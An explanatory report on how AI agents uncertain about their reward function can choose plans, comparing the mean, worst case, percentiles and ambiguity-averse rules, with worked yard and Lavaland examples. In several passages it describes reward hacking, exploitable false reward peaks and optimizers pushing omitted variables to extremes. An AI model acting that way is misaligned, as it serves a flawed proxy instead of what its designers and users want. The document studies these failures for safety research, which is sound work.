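# Risk-averse decision rules for AI agents uncertain about their reward function: conditional value at risk, percentiles and the soft minimum

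## What it means to be uncertain about the reward function

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function is the rule that scores what the agent does. Most methods assume this function is given, but in many applications nobody can write it down correctly, and the agent has to infer it from what people do, prefer or specify. This evidence usually fits many different reward functions, so the agent ends up with a list of candidates and a probability for each. It then has to act without knowing which candidate is correct.

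The agent then needs a decision rule to choose a plan when different plans are best under different candidate reward functions. The simplest rule maximizes the average score across the candidates. A risk-averse rule gives extra weight to the candidates under which a plan would turn out badly. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give two cases that call for different amounts of caution. A self-driving car detects an unfamiliar object on the road, and a vacuuming robot comes to an unfamiliar floor pattern. In both cases, the evidence leaves open how bad it would be to drive over what is ahead. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the vacuuming robot can mostly carry on because a mistake would do little harm.

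### Policies, rewards and returns

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function $r(s,a)$ that scores action $a$ in state $s$, a starting distribution over states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and its load, an action might be a move in some direction, and the transition probabilities would include the chance that a wheel slips. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

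A policy $\pi$ is a complete plan: it assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The return of a policy under a given reward function is the total reward that the policy collects on average:

$$\rho(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The expectation runs over everything random in the environment and in the policy itself, so one policy and one reward function yield exactly one number. (Some authors use "return" for the total reward of a single run, which varies from run to run. Here it always means the expected total.)

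The return splits into a part that depends on the policy and a part that depends on the reward function. If $u_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$\rho(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} u_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

For a given policy $\pi$, $u_\pi$ does not depend on the reward function. Once the agent knows how often the policy takes each action in each state, it can score the policy under many reward functions by multiplication and addition, without acting again.

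### Where the candidates come from

To apply Bayes' rule, the agent starts with a prior $P(R)$, the probability it assigns to each reward function $R$ before seeing any evidence. It multiplies this by the likelihood $P(D \mid R)$, the probability that a person with that reward function would have produced the evidence $D$. Rescaling the products to sum to one gives the posterior, the probability of each reward function given the evidence.

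Demonstrations are the oldest source. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that an expert's behaviour rarely contains enough information to single out one reward function. In their small example an expert keeps going back to a state from which chance leads on to any of three states, and a high reward at any one of the three would explain the behaviour. They therefore modelled the expert as someone who usually, though not infallibly, picks good actions:

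$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto \exp\big(c\, Q^*(s,a,R)\big)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the best return still attainable after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if $R$ is the true reward function, and $c$ measures confidence in the expert's skill. The observed actions shift probability toward reward functions under which they were good choices.

The rescaling is difficult because it requires a sum over every possible reward function. Ramachandran and Amir avoided it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two reward functions. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary reward function and proposes a small change. If the changed version is more probable, the algorithm moves to it. If it is less probable, the algorithm moves to it with a probability equal to the ratio. Over many steps, the algorithm visits probable reward functions often and improbable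 ones seldom. The result is a list $R_1, \dots, R_N$, in which each entry has probability $1/N$. Most of the decision rules use the posterior in this form.

Comparisons are a second source. A person looks at two stretches of behaviour, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one. The usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid R) = \frac{e^{c R(A)}}{e^{c R(A)} + e^{c R(B)}}$$

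With $c = 1$, the answer "$A$" has a probability of 0.88 under a candidate reward function that scores $A$ two points above $B$, and 0.12 under one that scores $B$ two points above $A$. Observing the answer "$A$" once therefore multiplies the odds of the first candidate relative to the second by about seven.

This likelihood also takes far less computation, because it needs only the scores of two recorded stretches of behaviour. The likelihood for demonstrations depends on the best possible behaviour, so each proposed reward function requires solving a new planning problem. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, measured the difference on Atari video games. Using 66 comparisons and a reward function that was a weighted sum of features a neural network had already learned, they produced 100,000 samples in about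 five minutes on a laptop. The older method needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample.

A hand-written reward function can also serve as evidence of what its designer wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume the designer wrote it with particular training environments in mind, and infer a posterior over the true reward function from it.

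Current systems often combine sources of evidence. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start from demonstrations, refine the result with comparisons, and represent the posterior by a set of samples. In their example, a person teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a human. The demonstrations are then informative about how much it matters to avoid a laptop, but misleading about how much it matters to keep away from people. Bayes' rule does not prevent this error, because the likelihood rests on an assumption about how the person produced the evidence. Merker and colleagues therefore discard what the demonstrations imply about the neglected features and ask about those features directly.

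When the reward function is a large neural network, developers often replace explicit sampling with an ensemble of several networks trained separately on the same task. The list of candidate reward functions can then be very short. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared a five-network ensemble with methods that used 100 samples from an explicit posterior. With five equally weighted networks, the smallest nonzero probability that can be represented is one in five, which seriously limits any rule concerned with rare bad cases.

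### From a row of returns to one number

Given $N$ candidates, each policy has $N$ returns:

$$\big(\rho(\pi, R_1),\ \rho(\pi, R_2),\ \dots,\ \rho(\pi, R_N)\big)$$

This row lists the return the policy would get if each candidate reward function were the true one. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues computed the whole row in one step by multiplying a matrix of sampled feature weights by the policy's average feature totals. A decision rule is a function $f$ that reduces the row to a single number, and the agent picks the policy with the largest number. For example, $f$ can be the mean or the minimum, which is the return under the least favourable candidate.

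Reducing a policy's returns under the candidate reward functions to one number discards information, and the choice of what to discard can reverse a ranking. In the game Beam Rider, the same researchers compared four policies of increasing skill with a fifth that did nothing. The inactive policy survived until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps and scored zero. Its mean return over the posterior was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best active policy, so an agent that considered only the mean would have chosen to do nothing. Over so long a game, a candidate that adds a small reward at every time step produces a large return, and one that subtracts a small amount produces a large loss. The 5th percentile of the inactive policy's returns was −1,557, against 31.5 for the best active policy.

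### Uncertainty about the objective and chance in the environment

Risk-averse reinforcement learning is an established field, but *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier work mainly assumed a known reward function and guarded against uncertain outcomes in the environment. Chance that remains however much the agent learns is called aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the reward function is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge.

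Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate two kinds of uncertainty with an automated taxi. At the start of the day, the taxi's navigation system does not know which roads are busy. It learns this by driving, but whether a particular traffic light turns red remains a matter of luck. Busy roads and red lights can both make a trip very long. In both cases, though, it is clear that the passenger wants to arrive soon.

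Suppose instead that the taxi is uncertain whether the passenger would rather arrive soon or avoid the motorway. More driving will not resolve this uncertainty, because an agent that learns from demonstrations or comparisons receives no true reward signal while it works. Its posterior changes only when a person supplies more evidence.

Uncertainty about the reward function differs from randomness in outcomes when a policy is run repeatedly. In one case, the reward function is known and a policy earns 20 or −10 on the toss of a coin. In another, nothing is random, but two equally probable candidate reward functions give the policy returns of 20 and −10. The odds are the same for a single run. Over a hundred runs, the first policy will average about 5 per run, whereas the second will earn either 20 every time or −10 every time, because the same reward function is true throughout, so losses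 from a mistaken objective accumulate instead of averaging out.

The mathematics separates the two by the point at which it applies the aversion to risk. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a utility function $U$ that penalizes low outcomes more than it rewards high ones. Let $G$ be the total reward of one run and $p_i$ the probability of candidate $i$. The agent can maximize either of two quantities:

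$$\sum_i p_i\, \mathbb{E}_i^\pi\big[U(G)\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_i p_i\, U\big(\mathbb{E}_i^\pi[G]\big)$$

The left-hand version applies $U$ to the outcome of every run. The right-hand version first averages over chance under each candidate and then applies $U$ to the resulting return, so only differences among the candidates count as risk. The left-hand version penalizes spread from both chance and differences among the candidates, although Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe it as sensitive to chance alone. In an environment without chance, the two versions are the same. Their candidates are whole models of the environment, but the right-hand version also applies directly when the candidates are reward functions.

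A rule applied to a policy's expected returns, one for each candidate reward function, guards against a wrong objective but ignores chance variation between runs. It treats a policy that smashes its cargo once in a thousand trips the same as a steadier policy with equal expected returns. A designer who also fears accidents has to account for them separately, either in the reward function or with a risk measure applied to individual runs.

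### Three routes across a yard

A small example lets us compare the rules by hand. A delivery robot must carry a parcel across a yard. People have shown it how to travel on the paving, but none of them went near a strip of bare soil that lies across the direct line. The posterior consists of ten equally probable reward functions. Under nine of them, the soil is ordinary ground, and under the tenth it is a newly sown flower bed with a large penalty for driving over it. The robot can take a shortcut across the soil, a middle route that clips one corner of it, or a detour that stays on the paving. Nothing in the yard is random, and all ten reward functions use the same scale and zero.

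| Route | Return under each of the nine | Return under the tenth | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −40 | 5 | −40 |
| Middle route | 6 | −10 | 4.4 | −10 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An agent that maximizes the mean takes the shortcut, since its average return of $(9 \times 10 - 40)/10 = 5$ is higher than 4.4 and 3. An agent that maximizes the minimum takes the detour, giving up 2 points of average return to guarantee 3 points whichever candidate is true.

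The choice that maximizes the mean depends on the candidates' probabilities. If the tenth candidate had a probability of 12% instead of 10%, with the other nine sharing the rest, the middle route would have the highest mean, 4.08 against 4 for the shortcut. Above 18.75%, the detour would have the highest mean. Maximizing the minimum selects the detour whether the tenth candidate has a probability of one in ten or one in a million, as long as it is on the list.

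Neither rule selects the middle route under the original probabilities, but a sensible person might. Its average return is 0.6 points lower than the shortcut's, and its possible loss is 10 instead of 40. Rules between the mean and the minimum can select such compromises because they give bad cases more weight than their probabilities alone would, without basing the choice only on the worst case. Brown and colleagues, for instance, mix the mean with conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst share of the candidates. The rest of this report focuses on these intermediate rules and when they improve on the plain average.

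## The case for simply maximizing expected reward

A robot that maximizes average reward takes the shortcut across the soil and accepts a one-in-ten chance of ruining a flower bed. Defenders of this rule argue that the robot should take that gamble unless the candidate reward functions contain wrong numbers, in which case people should fix the numbers and keep the rule.

### One reward function in place of the whole posterior

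Let candidate $R_i$ have probability $p_i$. The average return of a policy is then

$$\sum_i p_i\,\rho(\pi,R_i)=\sum_i p_i\sum_{s,a}u_\pi(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)$$

$$=\sum_{s,a}u_\pi(s,a)\Big[\sum_i p_i\,R_i(s,a)\Big]=\rho(\pi,\bar R)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean reward function, which gives each action in each state its average reward across the candidates. The second line only changes the order of the two sums, which is valid because $u_\pi$ is the same under every candidate. The agent can therefore average the candidates once, discard the posterior and solve an ordinary planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir proved this and used it to avoid a much harder direct search.

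In the yard, taking the shortcut across the soil loses 50 points under the tenth candidate reward function and none under the other nine. Under the mean reward function, the penalty is 5 points, so a robot that plans with the mean behaves exactly as if it knew that crossing the soil always loses 5 points.

The same policy also minimizes expected regret, the shortfall from the best return attainable under each candidate, because that best return does not depend on what the agent does. (Ramachandran and Amir state this for every norm that combines the shortfalls from different starting states. Their argument works for the plain sum but can fail for norms that weigh large shortfalls more heavily.) *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that if the lowest achievable expected regret is zero, the best policy for the mean reward function is also best under every candidate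 with nonzero probability, so it is optimal under both cautious and neutral rules.

Many systems are risk-neutral even though nobody decided they should be. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, using squared error as the loss. Squared error pushes predictions toward the mean, and they proved that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the output converges to the posterior mean reward. Planning with this mean reward maximizes expected return. In a simulated robot task, the network learned from gestures that only pointed toward a goal, and the resulting policies closed 82% of the distance to it, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward.

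In those experiments, the network sometimes produced rewards with false peaks that a policy could exploit when the labelled examples did not cover the states the policy might explore. The theorem applies to the true posterior mean, but a trained network may output something else in regions with few labelled examples, and an optimizer can end up in those regions.

The equivalence also assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward function. Rohin Shah noted in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) that if the agent can still gather information, fixing on the expected reward is almost always worse than continuing to learn.

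### Caution that is already in the numbers

The classic argument for maximizing the mean comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s considered a person choosing among gambles with known odds. They assumed that the person can compare any two gambles, that the comparisons are transitive, and that small enough changes in the odds do not reverse a strict preference. They also assumed independence, meaning that someone who prefers $X$ to $Y$ also prefers a coin toss between $X$ and $Z$ to a coin toss between $Y$ and $Z$. If a person meets these conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

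Utilities defined this way already record how the person feels about risk. Suppose that 10, 3 and −40 in the yard are true utilities of the robot's owner. The owner is then indifferent between 3 for certain and a gamble between 10 and −40 when the chance $q$ of the good outcome satisfies

$$10q-40(1-q)=3,\qquad\text{so } q=0.86$$

The shortcut offers a chance of 0.9, so the owner wants the robot to take it. A robot that takes the detour overrules a preference it was told about.

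If the owner would reject the gamble, then −40 was the wrong number for a ruined flower bed. Someone who prefers the detour at these odds must rate that outcome below −60, and once the candidate reward function uses that number, maximizing the mean avoids the shortcut without any special rule. If the owner has already lowered the number because they dislike the risk, a robot that also applies a risk-averse rule counts that dislike twice.

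I find no gap in this argument if its premise holds, but the premise is demanding because it requires the candidate reward functions to be utilities on a common scale.

 

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the standard argument derives utilities from preferences over arbitrary gambles, and that people may have no real preferences about many of these gambles. Uncertainty about a reward function produces gambles of this kind. The owner would have to compare "the robot crossed the soil and I do not mind" with "the robot crossed the soil and I do", and so compare two versions of their own values.

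When rewards are learned with the Bradley–Terry model, the model infers a large reward gap between two options if people choose one of them very consistently. Almost everyone picks eleven euros over ten, so it infers a large gap from a trivial difference. Such choices don't show which gambles a person would accept, so the double-counting objection holds only where someone has checked that the learned rewards behave like utilities.

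### Armstrong's better mixture

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has defended maximizing expected reward in a series of posts about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) describes an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spread over 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. The agent knows five variables that people care about. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. If its objective contains only the five known variables, it spends the whole budget on them. Maximizing the expected average of all 105 leads it to spend something on the unknown ones too, but almost nothing on a few "stiff" variables that need 40 times the investment.

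Armstrong then defines the objective as the lowest value among the 105 variables that people care about, and the agent maximizes its expected value. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about none of them is below 2%, so the agent raises all 1,005 variables together. The agent is still an ordinary maximizer of expected utility, though its behavior looks extremely cautious, because it takes the minimum only within each candidate reward function and averages across the candidates.

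Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, compares this with taking the minimum across the candidates themselves. There are three groups of variables: goods that add up, necessities without which the goods are worthless, and possible disasters. A candidate $\sigma$ is one guess about which variables in each group really matter, and its utility is

$$U_\sigma=\Big(\sum_{v\in\sigma_1}v\Big)\prod_{v\in\sigma_2}H(v)\;-\sum_{v\in\sigma_3}e^{-v}$$

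where $H(v)$ is 1 if $v$ is positive and 0 otherwise. (This corrects a slip in the posted formula that a commenter noticed.) Suppose that $n$ of $N$ possible necessities matter and one of the $N$ fails. The average loses the fraction $n/N$ of the value of the goods, while the minimum loses all of it. With one real necessity among a trillion trillion possible ones, an agent that maximizes the minimum must treat every one of them as indispensable.

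The problem gets worse if a variable that may be necessary has already failed. If we ignore the disasters and the goods are worth a million, the minimum is still zero, because some candidate reward function counts the failed variable as necessary. The agent would therefore accept an action that cuts the goods' value to 1 but has a one-in-a-billion chance of repairing the variable, since this raises the expected minimum from zero to one billionth. It would accept however much the goods were worth to begin with, which is why Armstrong calls the potential loss unbounded.

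The yard example has a milder version of the same fault. If the shortcut scored a million instead of 10 under the nine ordinary candidates, a robot that maximizes the minimum would still take the detour. So would one that maximizes conditional value at risk over the worst tenth, because both rules ignore the million. A rule that keeps some fixed weight on the mean would choose the shortcut once its reward was large enough, so the example is a much stronger objection to pure worst-case rules than to mixed ones.

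Armstrong argues that any good reason for using a minimum, or a smooth version of one, is also information about what people value. If the average has some problem P, the question is how bad P is and how much is worth giving up to avoid it. Adding the answer to the candidate reward functions means the improved average can trade P off against everything else. Armstrong calls this argument "not fully proven" and admits to building the average carefully but simply taking a hard minimum over the result. A minimum built with equal care would look more and more like the average.

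The post also concedes that, in practice, people may be too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs, in which case the cruder rule could turn out safer. I think this is the most important qualification, since the argument establishes what a designer with all the relevant knowledge could build, and designers use a minimum mostly when they lack that knowledge.

### When the average is safe to maximize

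*When Goodharting is optimal* sets out the conditions under which maximizing expected reward is the best approach. In one example, a robot can move left or right. It assigns 50.1% probability to a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for each turn on the left square, and 49.9% to one that gives the same for each turn on the right. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Armstrong argues that even someone who held the second set of values, and did not yet know which would turn out more probable, would endorse this policy, because moving back and forth wastes turns on the square between.

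The robot behaves differently if each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before. Armstrong uses a reward of $1/(\log n+1)$ after $n$ turns, which falls very slowly, together with a discount factor below 1. The robot then returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither probability is zero. Armstrong attributes much of the fear of maximizing an average to working with linear examples while knowing that human values have diminishing returns. For example, having twice as much friendship but no fun is much worse than having both.

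Many learned reward functions fail this condition by design. In the Atari experiments of Brown and colleagues, every candidate was a weighted sum of features, so the hundredth unit of a feature added as much as the first. An average of such candidates is also linear, so maximizing it does not inherently favor compromise. A risk-averse rule supplies some of the curvature that the candidates lack, and the double-counting argument does not apply to this reason for using one.

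Armstrong's other conditions are that the agent uses the whole mixture of candidate reward functions instead of only the most probable one, that the candidates share a sensible scale, and that the ideal reward function is among them and doesn't start with an unfairly low probability. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because learning methods usually favour simple explanations and will therefore tend to give the ideal reward function a lower starting probability if human values are complicated.

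If a variable is missing from every candidate reward function, no weighting can account for it, and neither can taking the minimum over the same candidates. Armstrong quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that an optimizer will often push the variables its objective omits to extreme values. For example, an objective written in terms of world GDP and human survival cannot protect happiness. Putting a variable in the wrong group, such as treating a necessity as an ordinary good, can do similar damage. Misjudging how many variables matter does less harm, because it only rescales parts of the average.

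### One more slightly wrong target

Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, doubts that averaging over candidate reward functions removes the danger of optimizing a wrong objective. If a slightly wrong objective is dangerous to optimize hard, so is a weighted sum of slightly wrong objectives, because the sum is also slightly wrong. It may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimization before it breaks down, but this would only reduce the danger. Averaging encourages hedging only weakly, because it still favours a policy that is terrible under one candidate if the policy is moderately better under many others.

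The agent weights each candidate reward function by its probability, which does not guarantee that candidate a share of the outcome. Suppose every candidate scores policies from 0 to 1 and the true one has probability 0.4. A policy that scores 0 under the true candidate and 1 under all the others has a mean of 0.6, so it beats a policy that scores 1 under the true candidate and 0 under the others, which has a mean of 0.4. The true candidate is guaranteed against this only if its probability is above one half. Demski grants that the worst case is less likely than it looks from this arithmetic, because plausible candidates have all fitted the same evidence and should overlap.

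The deeper objection is about where the probabilities come from. Maximizing the mean is the best policy if the true reward function is a draw from the posterior, or if the posterior expresses exactly what the designer believes. A practical system meets neither condition. Similarly, according to *AISC team report* (2023), Goodhart's law poses no problem for an agent whose beliefs about the quality of its approximation are correct. Demski had earlier argued that Bayesian reasoning at least prevents predictable disappointment, where the option with the best estimate tends to be one that the agent has overestimated. Demski withdrew this claim in the 2019 post because the correction works only relative to the agent's own prior. If the prior is wrong, estimates can stay too high even as evidence comes in.

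In a reply under the post, Armstrong agreed that the true reward function has to be among the candidates, and proposed defining human preferences as the output of a specified procedure so that it is included by definition. Armstrong also disputed the one-half threshold because it depends on value being roughly linear in resources. If the true reward function falls steeply when something essential is lost, giving that function even a small probability is enough to protect the essential thing.

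The yard example supports this, because the middle route has the higher mean once the tenth candidate scores the shortcut below −46, even though the flower bed has a probability of only 10%. But the protection depends on getting the size of the loss about right, and that estimate comes mostly from the prior because there were no demonstrations near the soil. Demski accepted that some further assumption is needed and preferred to look for it in the overlap between candidates. Whether the true reward function is usually among the candidates is partly an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

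### An opponent who chooses the worst case

A commenter on Armstrong's 2021 post raised a different difficulty, using the example of a vehicle that must cross ground where an opponent has hidden a limited number of landmines, some of them duds. If the driver can predict where the mines are, even only as probabilities, minimizing the expected chance of an explosion works. If the driver knows only that the opponent wants to cause an explosion, it is sensible to look for the worst distribution of mines and randomize the route to do well against it. The commenter observed that this resembles the minimum Armstrong had rejected.

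A driver must choose between two equally long roads, and an opponent who knows how the driver decides has one working mine to place. If the driver thinks both roads are equally dangerous, any fixed way of breaking the tie lets the opponent put the mine on the road the driver will take. Tossing a coin keeps the chance of an explosion at one half. A driver who maximizes expected utility may toss the coin but has no reason to, since all ways of choosing have the same expected value. Demski draws a similar conclusion and points to quantilization, a method in which the agent picks at random from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best.

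The objection to maximizing expected reward matters most when someone can tamper with the agent's evidence about its reward function. Ordinary uncertainty gives the agent no reason to act as though it faces an opponent. For example, a robot that is uncertain about a flower bed need not assume that the owner planted it as a trap.

### Odds that nobody knows

Decision theorists have a separate reason for departing from the average. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that black is less probable than red, and the second implies that it is more probable, so no single set of probabilities fits both.

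These choices violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, by which a preference between two options should not depend on cases where both give the same result. Adding yellow to both bets should therefore not change which one people prefer. People who choose this way are averse to ambiguity, which means they dislike unknown odds. Utilities measured on gambles with known odds do not capture this aversion, so acting on it does not count the same dislike twice. The 10% chance of a flower bed is arguably ambiguous, because it depends on a prior and on a model of how people demonstrate routes.

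In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for an agent that holds a set of probability distributions and maximizes the lowest expected utility across the set. They weakened independence so that it applies only when $Z$, the option mixed into both sides, has the same utility in every case. Mixing in anything else may provide a hedge, which can change which option is better. If the robot's owner trusts only that the chance of a flower bed lies between 5% and 15%, the worst value is 15%. The shortcut then scores 2.5, the middle route 3.6 and the detour 3, so the robot takes the middle route. If the set contains every distribution, the rule becomes the minimum over candidates.

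An expected-utility maximizer would reply that the owner should assign probabilities to the values between 5% and 15% as well. If these average out at 10%, linearity leads straight back to the shortcut. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji blocked this step in 2005. Applied to candidate reward functions, their rule maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i\,\phi\big(\rho(\pi,R_i)\big)$$

with a function $\phi$ that flattens out as returns rise. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's rule for epistemic risk has the same form. If $\phi$ is a negative exponential, the ranking of policies is that of the soft minimum. The axiom that goes is the reduction of compound lotteries, which tells an agent to multiply the two layers of probability together and treat the result as a single gamble. An agent that rejects it can accept a coin toss between 20 and −10 while refusing a policy that earns 20 or −10 depending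 on which of two equally probable reward functions is true.

Ellsberg's urn also shows that giving up these axioms can lead people to pay to reverse their own choices. Someone who has chosen "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" learns that the ball is not yellow. The choice is now between black and red, and an ambiguity-averse person may prefer red and pay a small fee to switch. An expected-utility maximizer who updates by Bayes' rule never pays to abandon a plan in this way.

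## Preparing for the worst sampled reward function

An agent cannot check every possible reward function, but it can sample several from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built such a planner to protect robots from gaps in hand-written reward functions.

In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target and expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass lawns. She trains a system to recognize these terrains and writes a reward function that favors dirt over grass. When the robot is in use, it comes to lava. The recognition system's output is meaningless for lava, so the resulting reward is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

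### A written reward function as evidence

Alice tested her reward function only in places without lava. A reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior there, so her choice of reward function is evidence about dirt and grass but not about lava. Inverse reward design turns this observation into a likelihood by assuming that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behavior in the training environment, as judged by the true reward function.

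Each reward function is a weighted sum of features. A trajectory $\xi$ is one complete run through the environment, $\phi(\xi)$ lists its feature totals, such as the number of grass cells crossed, and its score is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$ for a list of weights $w$. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, and let $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ be the average feature totals of a robot that follows them in the training environment. If the true weights are $w$, the probability that Alice writes $\tilde w$ is

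$$P(\tilde w\mid w)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\int \exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi(v)\big)\,dv$$

The numerator is large when Alice's reward function leads to behavior that scores well under the true weights. The number $\beta$ represents her skill as a designer. The normalizing constant $Z(w)$ adds up the same quantity over every reward function $v$ she could have written.

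A small example shows why the normalizing constant $Z$ matters. Suppose Alice could write only two reward functions, one that sends the robot around the grass and one that sends it across. Going around scores 8 and going across scores 5 under candidate A, while the scores are 8 and 10 under candidate B. Alice wrote the reward function that sends the robot around. With $\beta=1$, the numerator is $e^8$ for both candidates, so it does not favor either. Dividing by $Z$ gives Alice's choice a probability of 0.95 under A and 0.12 under B, which raises the odds of A over B by a factor of about eight. If B were true, Alice would probably have written the other reward function, since going across would score higher.

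Lava never occurs in training, so its feature total is zero whatever Alice writes. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the lava weight's posterior is the same as its prior. The robot ends up fairly sure about dirt and grass but completely unsure about lava.

$Z(w)$ is hard to compute because each value inside the integral requires solving a planning problem, and Alice could have written infinitely many reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a finite sample of reward functions. The robot solves the planning problem once for each sampled function and reuses the resulting feature totals for every candidate $w$.

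They found that it helped to add the candidate $w$ itself to the sum, at the cost of one more planning problem per candidate. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a reason: the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and the behavior that is best under $w$ supplies that term. (The formula in the 2017 paper lacks an exponential here, which the 2021 thesis restores.)

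The other approximation adds up over trajectories instead of reward functions:

$$Z(w)\approx\Big(\int \exp\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\Big)^{\beta}$$

This turns the problem into learning from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's reward function, then treats that behavior as $\beta$ demonstrations by an expert. $\beta$ is larger when Alice is assumed to be more skilled.

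### One minimum per route or one per step

The planner draws weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ from the posterior and looks for the trajectory with the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the worst case in two ways:

$$\max_\xi\,\min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(\xi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi\,\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

The left-hand version scores the whole trajectory under each sample and keeps the lowest total. The right-hand version takes the lowest score at each step, so the minimum can come from a different sample each time. The per-step version can never give a higher total than the whole-trajectory version, because the minimum at each step is at most the score under any one sample.

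Suppose a route crosses one cell of gravel and one of moss, both unfamiliar. One sample scores gravel at −10 and moss at 2, and another scores gravel at 2 and moss at −10. Both samples score the whole route at −8, so the whole-route minimum is −8. The per-step minimum is −20 because it adds the gravel penalty from one sample to the moss penalty from the other. The per-step planner therefore plans for a combination of penalties that neither sample contains.

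The per-step version is also easier to compute, because the lowest sampled score of each state is a reward function that any standard planner can maximize. The whole-route minimum does not split into separate scores for each state, so it requires a method such as the linear programming approach that Umar Syed, Michael Bowling and Robert Schapire described in 2008. This approach finds the largest number $z$ such that some policy has a return of at least $z$ under every sample.

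In a preliminary comparison, the per-step version was much better at keeping the robot off lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the samples represent the posterior only roughly. For example, suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sample gives each terrain a bad weight with a probability of one in ten, independently. With 20 samples, there is a 68% chance that every terrain has a bad weight in at least one of them, but only a 2% chance that at least one sample has bad weights for all three. On a route that crosses all three terrains, the per-step planner can account for the full danger even if the bad weights are in different samples, whereas the whole-route planner needs them all in the same sample.

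Their paper describes the planner as penalizing trajectories whose scores vary a lot between samples, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes it similarly. This is only half right, because unusually high scores don't affect the minimum. The minimum also depends on which outcome is set to score zero under every sample. Their paper tested three choices for that outcome, which a later section compares.

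### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the per-step planner in Lavaland, a grid in which a robot moves in four directions across dirt, grass and lava toward a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The true reward function favored reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The researchers compared the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava when it used their planner and when it took the written reward function literally.

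The experiment had four versions. In the simplest, each terrain, including lava, had its own feature, and the written reward function gave no reliable information about the weight on lava. This version tests for side effects, meaning damage to something the designer left out of the reward function.

Another version tested for reward hacking, where an agent scores well in a way the designer did not intend. Two sensors reported the terrain and always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A literal robot whose reward function relied on the first sensor could head for the lava. But a reward function that relied on the second sensor would have produced the same behavior in training, so the posterior includes both possibilities. The cautious robot therefore went to the target that both sensors recognized.

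The remaining two versions were harder because the robot had no feature for any terrain. Each cell produced 50 noisy readings whose average and spread depended on the terrain. The designer wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 sample readings from the three known terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as one of those terrains and attached the rewards to its output.

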